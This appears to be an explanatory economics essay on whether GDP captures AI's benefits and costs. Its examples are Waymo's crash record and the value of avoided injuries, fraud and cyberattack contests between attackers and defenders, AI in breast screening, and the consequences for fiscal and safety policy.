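Three researchers started with 1,692 federal reports on driverless vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. After they removed many duplicates and events such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, 736 crashes remained. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Over the same period, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles, and people drove 222 billion miles in the same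 urban areas.

| Police-reportable crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure rests on two crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than human drivers', almost the same as the company's own figure. In two-vehicle collisions, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and other vehicles rear-ended them 13 times, which helps explain why rear-end crashes have fallen least.

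The two human benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco. Adjusted upward for unreported crashes, the IIHS injury rates are 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, within a few hundredths of Waymo's benchmarks. In San Francisco, the adjusted IIHS rate is 1.87, while Waymo uses 6.71. Most of that gap is probably geographic, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. Waymo's approach is closer to the right comparison, since a human taxi driver would have worked those streets too. But with the lower San Francisco rate, Waymo's cars would have avoided about 440 injury crashes, so the total is much less certain than the finding that they crash less.

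### Gaps in the crash data

Serious crashes are rare, even among human drivers. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had 58. That is clearly an improvement, but three crashes are too few to show how the improvement varies between cities. Fatal crashes are rarer still. The IIHS data cover 50 million miles and contain no fatal Waymo crash, but human drivers in those areas would have been in only about 1.1 over that distance. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no fatal crash.

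The evidence also leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

Waymo's injury figures look better partly because its cars are often empty when they crash. Nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, and 25 of those 31 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with passengers. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it could disappear if robotaxis add traffic by driving around between fares.

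Nobody can repeat the exercise for other companies, because US rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its full mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion. Since June 2025, the damage thresholds in the federal reporting rules have been closer to those for human drivers, which should make future comparisons easier.

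Insurers want different data. NAMIC, a trade association, told the Senate in its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026) that insurers should have access to crash data for setting premiums. It supported a bill that would make companies report their mileage. APCIA (2026), another insurers' association, wants insurers to be able to identify a vehicle's driving systems and software. Washington's *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026) reports that NAMIC also wants credible claims data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of crashes before insurers charge less for automated miles.

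Repair costs affect GDP as well as premiums. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors in exposed places. If they have 68% fewer crashes but each crash costs three times as much to repair, the total repair bill falls by only 4%. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, provides some of the missing evidence on these costs by examining Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles. But Waymo staff helped to write it, and liability claims cover harm to other people and their property, not repairs to Waymo's own cars.

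### The value of a statistical life

Repair bills say nothing about what it is worth to escape injury or death. For that, governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total that many people together would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one death avoided:

VSL = what each person would pay ÷ the cut in each person's risk of dying

Suppose a safety device cuts each user's chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and the average user would pay $142 for it. Among 100,000 users, the device prevents one death on average, and together they would pay $14.2 million. That is the official US value of a statistical life for 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates. It adjusts the value for prices and real incomes, starting from the $9.1 million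 for 2012 adopted in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013).

The name is misleading because the $14.2 million figure describes only how much money people will trade for a slightly lower risk of death. Nobody in the example would sell their life for that amount.

Economists mostly infer the value of a statistical life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs and from what people spend on safety products. Both methods assume that people understand the risks, but a roofer may not know how dangerous the job is, or may have no better offer. The resulting estimates range from a few million dollars to more than $30 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation advises analysts to test their results with values 40% above and below its own, which for 2025 gives a range of $8.5 million to $19.9 million.

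Like other willingness-to-pay figures, the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with income. US agencies avoid the worst consequence, valuing rich people's lives above poor people's, by using one figure for everyone, but they still raise that figure as the country gets richer.

Age is another source of dispute. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. It withdrew the rule in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi, who told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. Parents may well pay more to protect a child than themselves, and a single figure for everyone gives a 90-year-old's life the same value as a child's, although the child loses far more years.

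The hardest problem for national accounts is that the value of a statistical life (VSL) can't be applied to all deaths at once. About three million Americans die each year, and valuing each death at $14.2 million gives a total of more than $42 trillion, which exceeds US GDP. People can't spend more than they have on avoiding risks. VSL is therefore suitable for valuing small changes in risk, such as those from safer cars, but not health or life as a whole.

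### Longer lives in measures of welfare

The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow found a way to include longer life in a broader measure of living standards. In a paper of 2016, *Beyond GDP?*, they ask how much consumption a person would give up, or need, to be as well off in one country as in another. Their measure covers consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy. If leisure and inequality stay the same, it grows roughly like this:

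growth in welfare = growth in consumption + (ū + ln c) × growth in life expectancy

Here c is consumption relative to the average American's in 2006, and ū is the value of being alive for a year at that average. Jones and Klenow set ū at about 5, to match a VSL of around $6 million. For the average American of 2006, ln c is zero, so a 1% longer life is worth about as much as 5% more consumption.

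At the 2019 rate of about 11 road deaths a year per 100,000 Americans, roughly 0.9% of people will die on the roads. If each loses 38 years, ending road deaths would add about a third of a year to a life expectancy of 79, or 0.42%. Multiplying by 5 gives a gain equal to about 2.1% of consumption. GDP would include only the work the victims would have done. The formula counts only years of life, so it leaves out the harm to a driver who survives with a permanent injury.

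Health satellite accounts are a narrower approach. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes one that groups medical spending by the illness or injury treated, so readers can see whether the country spends less on injuries because fewer people get hurt or because each treatment costs less. In 2022, Harvard economist David Cutler and colleagues went further by comparing the health gains of older Americans with the cost of treating them, and found that the productivity of that care rose by 1.5% a year from 1999 to 2012.

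Like a price index for heart attack treatment, an account of this kind assesses treatment, so it misses the benefit when a car brakes in time and nobody is hurt. The official account would record the fall in spending on injuries, but not the value of avoiding them. Jones and Klenow's measure would at least count an avoided death, whatever prevented it.

### What crashes cost the United States

The US road safety agency has studied the cost of crashes in far more detail. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated that 14.2 million crashes in 2019 killed 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and cost $340 billion, or 1.6% of GDP. Including lost quality of life, the total was $1.37 trillion, or about 6.4% of GDP. Other agencies use the same approach, including the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which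 regulates lorries and buses, in its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025).

The economic costs come from hospital records, insurance data and estimates of lost earnings. To value quality of life, the researchers gave each injury a share of the official 2019 value of a statistical life, $10.9 million, based on how much health the victim loses.

| Injury | People in 2019 | Economic cost per person | Lost quality of life per person |
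|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3.9 million | $19,000 | $41,000 |
| Moderate | 427,000 | $71,000 | $402,000 |
| Serious | 141,000 | $281,000 | $1.8 million |
| Severe | 19,000 | $676,000 | $2.9 million |
| Critical | 7,200 | $979,000 | $5.1 million |
| Death | 36,500 | $1.6 million | $9.7 million |

A death costs the health system about $17,000, while a critically injured survivor needs about $363,000 of medical care. If a better braking system turned deaths into critical injuries, medical spending would rise, although almost everyone would call the change in outcomes an improvement.

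Quality-of-life losses make up 75% of the total, so the total depends mostly on the value of a statistical life (VSL) used. Blincoe and colleagues got $869 billion with a VSL 40% lower and $1.76 trillion with one 40% higher.

### Where the 841 avoided crashes go

These costs are per person, so we need to know how many people the avoided crashes would have hurt. Nationally, 3.27 million crashes with non-fatal injuries hurt 4.47 million people, or about 1.4 per crash. The average such crash, including costs for the uninjured people involved, costs about $55,000 in economic terms and a further $206,000 in lost quality of life. The table multiplies those averages by Waymo's 841 avoided crashes, in 2019 prices. It sorts each cost by what happens to GDP when the crash doesn't occur, assuming households would have paid for the repairs and treatment.

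| Cost | All US crashes, 2019 ($ billion) | 841 injury crashes ($ million) | Effect on GDP of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 115.3 | 13.7 | Lower, until workers move |
| Medical care | 30.9 | 7.8 | Lower, until workers move |
| Insurance administration | 29.5 | 4.7 | Lower, until workers move |
| Legal costs | 16.7 | 3.0 | Lower, until workers move |
| Emergency services | 1.3 | 0.2 | Lower, until workers move |
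| Lost paid work | 75.5 | 9.9 | Higher |
| Disruption to employers | 3.8 | 0.4 | Higher |
| Lost unpaid work at home | 30.8 | 4.1 | Unrecorded |
| Congestion | 36.0 | 2.6 | Mostly unrecorded |
| Lost quality of life | 1,025.6 | 173.3 | Unrecorded |
| Total | 1,365.4 | 219.7 | |

The avoided crashes are worth about $220 million, or 81 cents for every mile that Waymo's cars drove. GDP leaves out about $180 million of that, or 82%.

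Some entries could go in more than one row. Congestion costs include fuel, which counts in GDP when households buy it, and delays to delivery vans, which reduce their owners' output, but most of the total is drivers' own time. Ambulance crews would probably answer other calls, so spending on them might not fall. Lost paid work covers the rest of the victim's career, discounted at 3% a year, so the $9.9 million reaches GDP over decades.

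The effect on GDP depends on who would have paid for the crashes and what work the mechanics, nurses and lawyers do instead. Businesses would have owned some of the vehicles, because a robotaxi often replaces a human-driven taxi, but the car it would have hit usually belongs to a household. The redeployment formula, F × (s − i) + H, gives the range of possible effects. F is the $29 million of defensive spending in the top five rows, s is the share of it that businesses would have paid, i is the share that the economy fails to replace with other output, and H is the $10 million of recovered work and avoided disruption.

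| Who paid, and what the freed workers do | Change in GDP ($ million) | Benefits outside GDP ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Households paid, workers stay idle | −19 | 180 |
| Households paid, workers find other jobs | +10 | 180 |
| Businesses paid 30%, workers find other jobs | +19 | 180 |
| Businesses paid everything, workers find other jobs | +40 | 180 |

The gains in the top half of the cost table will reappear as other output if the displaced workers find jobs. Even if they all do, GDP will include only part of the benefit, because most of it does not come from reduced spending. Subtracting repairs and medical bills from GDP would add at most $29 million to the recorded gain. Measuring the rest requires a direct estimate of what safety is worth to people.

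That estimate is also the least certain part. Quality of life would be worth about $94 million with a VSL 40% lower and $249 million with one 40% higher. Even with the lower VSL, GDP would miss 72% of the benefit. Police severity codes provide another check. If 55 of the crashes each left one person with an incapacitating injury, and the other 786 each hurt one person less badly, the total would be between $136 million and $208 million at the agency's costs for those codes. Using the lower San Francisco benchmark would cut the $220 million to about $115 million.

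Including other omitted costs would raise the estimate. The calculation uses average costs for crashes in which nobody died, and each death avoided would add $11.3 million. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were in about six fatal crashes per 271.3 million miles. The calculation also leaves out crashes that damage only vehicles. It uses 2019 prices, and the official value of a statistical life (VSL) has since risen by 30%.

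None of this counts the cost of building and running the cars, which a full comparison would have to subtract.

### How much growth the statistics could miss

The saving of 81 cents per mile can't be applied to all 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year. That would give about $2.6 trillion, nearly twice the cost of every crash in the country. The total is too high partly because Waymo's streets have more crashes per mile than the average American road, and partly because when two driverless cars avoid hitting each other, the method counts a whole avoided crash for each.

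The total cost of crashes is a safer starting point, since it caps what ending them can be worth. If crash costs are a share s of GDP and vanish over T years, the error in measured growth is limited to about:

error in annual growth = s ÷ T

Suppose GDP is $100 and crashes cost $1.60. In the worst case, the repairs and hospital bills disappear, nothing replaces them, and GDP falls by $1.60, although nobody has lost anything they wanted for its own sake. If that takes 20 years, measured growth is 0.08 percentage points a year lower over that period, then returns to normal. In practice the error would be smaller, because work no longer lost to crashes would offset part of the fall.

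| Annual effect, in percentage points | s | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic costs only | 1.6% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| With lost quality of life | 6.4% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The top row is the most that ending crashes could distort GDP growth. The bottom row is roughly how much faster well-being would grow than a perfectly accurate GDP, which was never meant to include pain or the years lost to early death. US productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since 1947, so an extra 0.32 points would be a large gain for people, while 0.08 points would be hard to see in the official figures.

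The formula gives an average, but new technology rarely spreads evenly. If half of a 20-year fall in crashes came in the five fastest years, the top-row effect would be 0.16 points a year in those years and smaller in the others.

T is also likely to be long. The average car on US roads is more than 12 years old, so even if every new car drove itself from tomorrow, human drivers would be on the roads for decades. Waymo's entire record of 271.3 million miles is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. US road deaths took 53 years to fall 80%, from 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 1.1 in 2019, which is about as large as the reduction Waymo reports for injury crashes.

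## Fraud, errors and cyberattacks: whether AI lowers harm or raises the cost of defence

Fraudsters and hackers change their methods when defences improve, and they can buy AI too. Waymo's cars face no such opponent, which is partly why they crash less than human drivers. If both attackers and defenders get better tools, AI might leave losses unchanged while raising what everyone spends on attack and defence. Using AI to prevent errors poses a milder version of the problem, because AI makes its own mistakes and somebody has to check for them.

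### What theft costs a country

In a 1967 article, the economist Gordon Tullock argued that theft leaves a country worse off, even though the money only moves from victim to thief, because thieves put work into stealing and everyone else puts work into stopping them. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalled that two journals rejected the article as wrong and a third as already well known.

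Usher (1987), in *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency*, divided the cost of theft into four parts: the thief's labour, the victim's defensive labour, goods destroyed in the theft, and useful activity that people give up because of it. Suppose a phone fraud gang takes $100,000 from a bank's customers. Its members could have earned $30,000 in honest jobs, the bank spends $25,000 on checks, and customers who stop shopping online lose $5,000 of benefit. The country loses the last three amounts, $60,000 in total. The bank and its customers lose $130,000, because their loss includes the stolen money. *Individual precautions to prevent theft* (1991) counts a victim's total cost as the amount stolen plus the cost of precautions.

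This gap gives people a reason to spend too much on defence. A bank gains by spending $90 to stop a $100 theft. If the thief robs another bank's customer instead, the country has used up $90 of work and $100 is still stolen.

The amount stolen can be a rough guide to the effort wasted on scams. If anyone can become a scammer, newcomers will join until the money they steal barely covers their time and expenses, so $100,000 of thefts implies nearly $100,000 of wasted effort. The estimate is less reliable where people can't freely join the trade. Some of the call centres behind today's scams hold trafficked people, whose suffering isn't part of the bank's costs or the gang's.

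### A contest between a thief and an owner

Economists often model such struggles as a Tullock contest, in which effort raises the odds of winning but never guarantees it:

thief's chance = A^τ ÷ (A^τ + D^τ)

A is the thief's effort, D is the owner's, and τ sets how strongly extra effort changes the odds. If a thief with a 50% chance of success doubles his effort while the owner's stays the same, his chance rises to 67% when τ = 1, but only to 59% when τ = 0.5.

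If the prize is $100 and the two sides are equally good, each spends τ/4 of it, which follows from a formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021). With τ = 1, each spends $25 and the thief takes $50 on average. The table shows the results when AI cuts the cost of effort to a quarter for one side or both.

| What AI changes | Stolen | Each side spends | Resources used up | Owner's total cost |
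|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | $25 | $50 | $75 |
| Effort is four times cheaper for both | $50 | $25 | $50 | $75 |
| Cheaper for both, and τ rises to 1.5 | $50 | $37.50 | $75 | $87.50 |
| Cheaper for both, and τ falls to 0.5 | $50 | $12.50 | $25 | $62.50 |
| Cheaper for the thief only | $80 | $16 | $32 | $96 |
| Cheaper for the owner only | $20 | $16 | $32 | $36 |

When both sides get cheaper tools, each buys four times as much effort for the same $25 and the odds don't move. Spending changes only if AI also changes τ. One reason to expect a rise is that software scales better than people. A gang that recruits callers finds each extra good one harder to get, but it can run another copy of a program at about the same cost as the last. In the formula that *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives, the share of the prize that contestants spend is:

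share spent = (1/γ) × (N − 1)/N

N is the number of contestants and γ measures how steeply the cost of effort rises. If AI lowers γ from 2 to 1, two contestants together go from spending 25% of the prize to 50%. With γ at 1, ten contestants would spend 90%.

When only the thief's tools get cheaper, the resources used up fall from $50 to $32, but the owner is $21 worse off. Tullock's accounting still counts this as an improvement because it values a dollar the same whether the thief or the owner has it. Anyone who rejects that assumption should add the stolen money to the resources used up. The total then rises from $100 to $112.

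The model also assumes a fixed number of targets, but cheap tools are likely to increase it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) explains that an attacker goes ahead only if the expected takings exceed the cost. A scam that earns $1,000 from one person in 50 is profitable only if each attempt costs less than $20. A scammer who spends $50 writing each message by hand will leave these people alone, while one who spends 50 cents generating it with a chatbot will target them. The survey expects breaches to become more likely as both sides put in more effort, although that depends on its assumption that AI helps attackers more than defenders. It also notes that victims often lose more than attackers gain, for example when news of a $1 million theft drives away customers.

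### Rivalry between honest firms

The same reasoning applies to lawful competition. Adair Turner's *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, as published in Gulf Times, gives the example of lawyers who use language models to analyse every possible precedent. If the opposing firm does the same, neither gains a lasting advantage. Marketing departments that target customers more precisely are in the same position, and Turner sees no gain for consumers or boost to GDP. He notes that employment and pay in commercial law have kept growing despite two decades of warnings about automation.

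Turner is right about GDP when businesses pay, because their legal and marketing bills are intermediate spending. But when both sides in a divorce hire lawyers, the fees are household consumption, so an arms race between the lawyers adds to GDP. His claim that nobody benefits is too strong for law and advertising. Better research on both sides may help a judge reach the right decision, and an advert sometimes tells people about a product they want. Fraud has no such benefit, so his claim fits it better.

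### What British banks stopped and what they lost

Britain has some of the most detailed fraud figures. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (UK Finance, 2026) says that members of UK Finance, the banks' trade body, prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, up 11%. That was 70p of every £1 criminals tried to steal this way. Across all types of payment fraud, criminals stole £1.28 billion, up 4%, in a record 4.06 million cases. The figures for payment cards go back further.

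| UK card fraud | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented | £986m | £1,333m | +35% |
| Stolen | £618m | £595m | −4% |
| Cases | 1.82 million | 3.78 million | +107% |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 | −54% |
| Stolen, as a share of card spending | 0.084% | 0.057% | −32% |

This looks a lot like the contest in which both sides improve. Criminals attempted more fraud and banks blocked more, while the sum stolen hardly changed. But card spending grew over the decade, and losses fell by about a third relative to that spending, so banks more than kept pace with the growing opportunity for fraud. Customers bore part of the burden, because fraud affected twice as many cards and each case meant a call to the bank, even though banks refund nearly all such losses.

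The series can't show how much AI contributed, because banks also introduced one-time passcodes. These have brought down the average loss, even though criminals trick some people into reading the codes out.

Losses to authorised fraud, where criminals persuade the victim to make the payment, rose 19% to £576 million in 2025. Scams that divert a genuine payment, such as a fake email with a solicitor's new bank details, now account for just under a quarter of these losses, down from over half in 2020. Banks can catch these scams by checking the account name or showing a warning. Losses to investment, purchase, romance and advance fee scams rose 35% to £437 million. Warnings work badly against these because the victim trusts the person they are paying. Some of the 2025 losses come from scams that began years earlier, since victims can take that long to realise. Even so, the pattern suggests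 that criminals moved towards the frauds that banks find hardest to stop.

BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, counted 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Authorised cases rose only 7%, so if the sample is representative, banks and their customers resisted most of the extra attempts. UK Finance (2026) says in a press release that criminals currently have the technological advantage and use AI to industrialise their operations. It is campaigning for technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of fraud, so it has reason to stress the size of the threat.

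### How much of the "prevented" money was ever at risk

A figure for prevented losses depends on what would have happened without the defence. UK Finance describes agreed definitions and several rounds of checks on its members' data, but these establish only how much the banks blocked, which can differ from how much criminals would otherwise have taken.

- A criminal whose £500 purchase fails may try the same card five times and succeed on another. The bank records £2,500 as prevented and £500 as stolen, although only £500 was ever likely to go.
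- Some blocked payments are genuine, and not every customer rings up to say so.
- More attacks raise the total automatically. If attempts double and the bank still stops 70%, prevented fraud doubles and so do losses. UK Finance itself reads the 11% rise as a sign of more attacks.
- Criminals who never try because the defences look strong do not appear at all.

A bank could test its own estimate of the fraud it prevents. Suppose it flags 100,000 payments a year, with an average value of $80, and reports $8 million as prevented. It could let a random 1% of them through. If 400 of those 1,000 payments turned out to be fraudulent, the true figure would be nearer $3.2 million, and the bank would have refused about 60,000 honest payments. The test would cost it $32,000 in fraud losses. Because blocked thieves may try again, the bank would also have to put some randomly chosen accounts on the old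 system and compare total losses per account. Even that comparison would miss thieves who moved to another bank.

The best-known US government figure is older and combines prevention with recovery, and fraud with honest mistakes. The Treasury announced that it had prevented or recovered over $4 billion of fraudulent and improper payments in fiscal 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before, and Government Executive (2024) reported that machine learning was part of the reason. The breakdown in CDO Magazine attributes $2.5 billion to identifying high-risk transactions, $500 million to risk-based screening and $180 million to changes in payment schedules. It names machine learning only for the remaining $1 billion, which the Treasury recovered after cheque fraud had taken place. In an earlier statement the U.S. Department of the Treasury said that cheque fraud had risen 385% since the pandemic,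 so it would probably have recovered more money even with unchanged methods.

### What AI-assisted scams take

Figures for the harm AI does have the same weakness. The FBI's complaint centre first reported AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures, recording 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Those losses are about 4% of the $20.877 billion in total reported losses given in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

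iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the bureau confirmed AI's role in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, and that the FBI thinks its AI totals may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, so the $893 million is a reasonable minimum for losses in which AI played a part. It is not a minimum for the losses that AI caused. A man who sends $40,000 to a fake broker with a cloned voice might have sent it to a good mimic. The three costliest crimes on the FBI's list for 2025 were investment fraud, compromised business email ($3 billion) and fake technical support ($2.1 billion), all of which criminals practised before chatbots existed.

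The FBI also estimates that contacting more than 8,000 people in the middle of cryptocurrency scams since 2024 has cut losses by over $500 million. That estimate, about $62,000 a person, depends on how much more each victim would have sent without the FBI's contact.

### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that attacks by people using AI had increased sharply since September, CyberScoop reported. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek.

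The NCSC found no new techniques, but AI had made existing ones faster, cheaper and more persistent, as the model predicts when theft takes less effort. The agency also thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks it had seen. If so, much of the extra spending will go on overdue security maintenance, and spending need not keep rising.

A theoretical paper by Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives a reason to be less hopeful. It models the chance of a breach as:

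chance of breach = q₀h ÷ [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance when neither side uses AI, h is the boost that AI gives the attacker, and d is the defender's investment in AI. δ is how well that investment works, which falls as attackers learn to evade it, and s is how useful the defender's warning signals are. If a firm faces a 20% chance of a breach and buys enough AI to make δds equal 3, its risk falls to 6%. If attackers then adopt AI that doubles h and halves δ, the risk climbs back to 17%. The firm is now paying heavily to be slightly safer than it was at the start, but dropping its defences would raise the risk to 33%. More defence also gives attackers more to gain from evading it.

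Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and fix the flaws they find before attackers exploit them. Bono expects this to narrow the attackers' advantage without removing it, because attackers can adapt at once, while defenders have to make sure that each fix doesn't break something else. If an AI tool finds 200 flaws in a hospital's systems overnight and the staff can safely install ten fixes a week, the last flaw stays open for 20 weeks. Bono's model may be too pessimistic, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. A burst of attacks and repairs could therefore leave systems safer than before.

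Bono also argues that firms buy too much of the wrong protection. A firm's private defences partly push attackers towards other firms, as a burglar alarm may send a burglar next door. Shared warnings help everyone, because an attack on one company's email can reveal how to detect the next attack, but no firm gets the full benefit of sharing them. The paper gives reasons for this conclusion but does not prove it for many defenders at once. If the argument is right, a rise in security budgets is poor evidence that people are safer.

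The research firm Gartner forecast in July 2025 that worldwide spending on information security would grow from $193 billion in 2024 to $213 billion in 2025 and $240 billion in 2026. The forecast predates the autumn's attacks and also reflects ordinary growth in the number of systems that need protecting.

### Medical errors and the cost of checking

Tumours don't adapt to better detection as fraudsters and hackers do, so AI has a clearer chance to reduce harm in cancer screening. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Kristina Lång and colleagues published the first results, for 80,033 women, in The Lancet Oncology in 2023. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI scored the scans and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and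 found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the standard group.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent more harm, because some would never have caused symptoms. A better test is how many cancers appear between screenings, after a scan that seemed clear. Among all of the roughly 106,000 women, that rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to results published in The Lancet in 2026, a difference that could easily be chance. So AI cut the number of readings by nearly half and was at least not clearly worse at catching dangerous cancers. The trial counted readings rather than reading time, and a scan covered in AI markings may take longer to read.

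The readings in MASAI already include the work of checking the AI, because a radiologist looked at every scan. Checking can be worse outside a trial. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 discharge letters for a hospital, saving doctors six minutes per letter, or 100 hours in total, and makes a serious mistake in 30 of them. Each mistake that checking misses takes five hours to put right.

| | Careful check | Quick skim |
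|---|---|---|
| Time saved on writing | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Time per letter spent checking | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total time spent checking | 67 hours | 17 hours |
| Mistakes that slip through | 3 | 20 |
| Time spent putting them right | 15 hours | 100 hours |
| Net time saved | 18 hours | −17 hours |

The quick skim looks more efficient on the day because the cost of its mistakes shows up weeks later, perhaps in another department. Neither column includes the harm to patients.

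### Where the direction is known

Evidence on harm and evidence on the cost of defence rarely come from the same place, so few areas have a clear net result.

| Area | Harm | Cost of defence | Net effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in MASAI | Same or lower | Lower | Better |
| UK card fraud, 2016–2025 | Lower relative to spending | Unknown | Probably better, AI's share unknown |
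| UK authorised fraud, 2025 | Higher | Unknown | Worse, AI's share unknown |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | Higher | Higher | Worse so far |

Only the first of these results comes from an experiment. The last could reverse if firms install the fixes they have put off. A year of data on successful breaches would be more informative than a count of attacks.

### When the cost of defence raises GDP

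When AI makes a harm more likely, GDP can miss the loss or record it as growth. Suppose 1,000 workers make things people want and another 20 people are unemployed. Scammers then start using AI, and it takes 20 people working on protection to bring losses back to their previous level.

| Who pays for the protection | Who supplies it | Things people want | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, before scammers had AI | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
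| Households or government | Workers from other jobs | 980 | 1,000 |
| Households or government | People who had no job | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Businesses | Workers from other jobs | 980 | 980 |
| Businesses | People who had no job | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If households subscribe to a scam filter and its makers leave other jobs, GDP doesn't change, but people have 2% less of what they want, such as meals and haircuts. If the makers had no job before, GDP grows by 2%, although people are no safer and have no more meals or haircuts. If businesses pay for the filter, GDP correctly measures the things people want, and output per worker falls by 2% whether or not the makers had jobs before.

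GDP can rise when someone else pays for the same work. If banks drop their fraud checks and the same 20 people sell those checks to households as an app, GDP rises from 980 to 1,000. In Britain, the financial industry funds a specialist police unit for payment crime, work that taxes pay for elsewhere. If statisticians treat the industry's contribution as a purchase of services, it counts as an input, whereas government spending on the same officers would count as final spending.

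Statisticians could in principle correct the household case through the deflator. If a family used to bank safely for nothing and now needs a $60 filter to be equally safe, the price of safe banking has risen and the family's real consumption of it has not grown. But price collectors see a new product, and they have no measure of how dangerous an ordinary bank account has become. GDP includes the sale of the filter but, as Turner points out more generally, it does not include deepfake scams and other harms from AI.

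## What policy decisions depend on the measure

Household spending on a scam filter can raise GDP without making anybody safer, and a fall in crashes can lower GDP for a while even though people are better off. A finance minister should still use GDP to forecast tax revenue, but a minister choosing between AI projects should not rely on it.

### Taxes, debt and interest rates

Governments tax recorded income and spending, so unrecorded gains bring in no revenue. Suppose a government borrows $2 billion at 4% interest to buy buses with automatic braking, and the buses prevent $1 billion of harm a year. In the Waymo example, GDP rose by roughly a tenth of the total benefit, assuming businesses would have paid 30% of the bills and the freed workers found other jobs. At that ratio, the buses would raise GDP by $100 million. If taxes take 30% of that, the government collects an extra $30 million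 a year but pays $80 million in interest.

The buses are an excellent purchase, but they add $50 million a year to the deficit, which ministers have to cover by raising tax rates or cutting other spending. Hospitals with fewer crash victims might save some of the money, but only if ministers cut the hospitals' budgets instead of letting them treat other patients.

Lenders also judge a government by its debt as a share of GDP. If the economic costs of US crashes, about 1.6% of GDP, disappeared and nothing replaced them, the ratio for a country whose debt equalled its GDP would rise from 100% to 101.6%, and the government would lose the tax on mechanics' wages. A better measure of welfare would show that people had gained, but would not help the government pay its lenders.

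Central banks set interest rates mainly to control inflation. Avoided pain is not relevant to that, but idle mechanics are a reason to cut rates. Errors in the price index matter more. If the index misses the longer life of AI-designed goods and shows 2% inflation when the true rate is 1.6%, a central bank aiming for 2% will keep interest rates slightly too high. Pensions that rise with the index will also grow too fast. After ten years, a $20,000 pension would be about $940 a year larger than needed to keep up with prices.

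### How US safety rules count avoided deaths

Safety regulators can count avoided deaths as benefits without relying on GDP. US agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993 (Robinson 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office, oversees these assessments and issues the guidance for them, known as Circular A-4. An agency typically multiplies the number of deaths a rule would prevent by the value of a statistical life, adds the other benefits and subtracts the costs. A rule that requires automatic braking can pass this test even if it never raises GDP.

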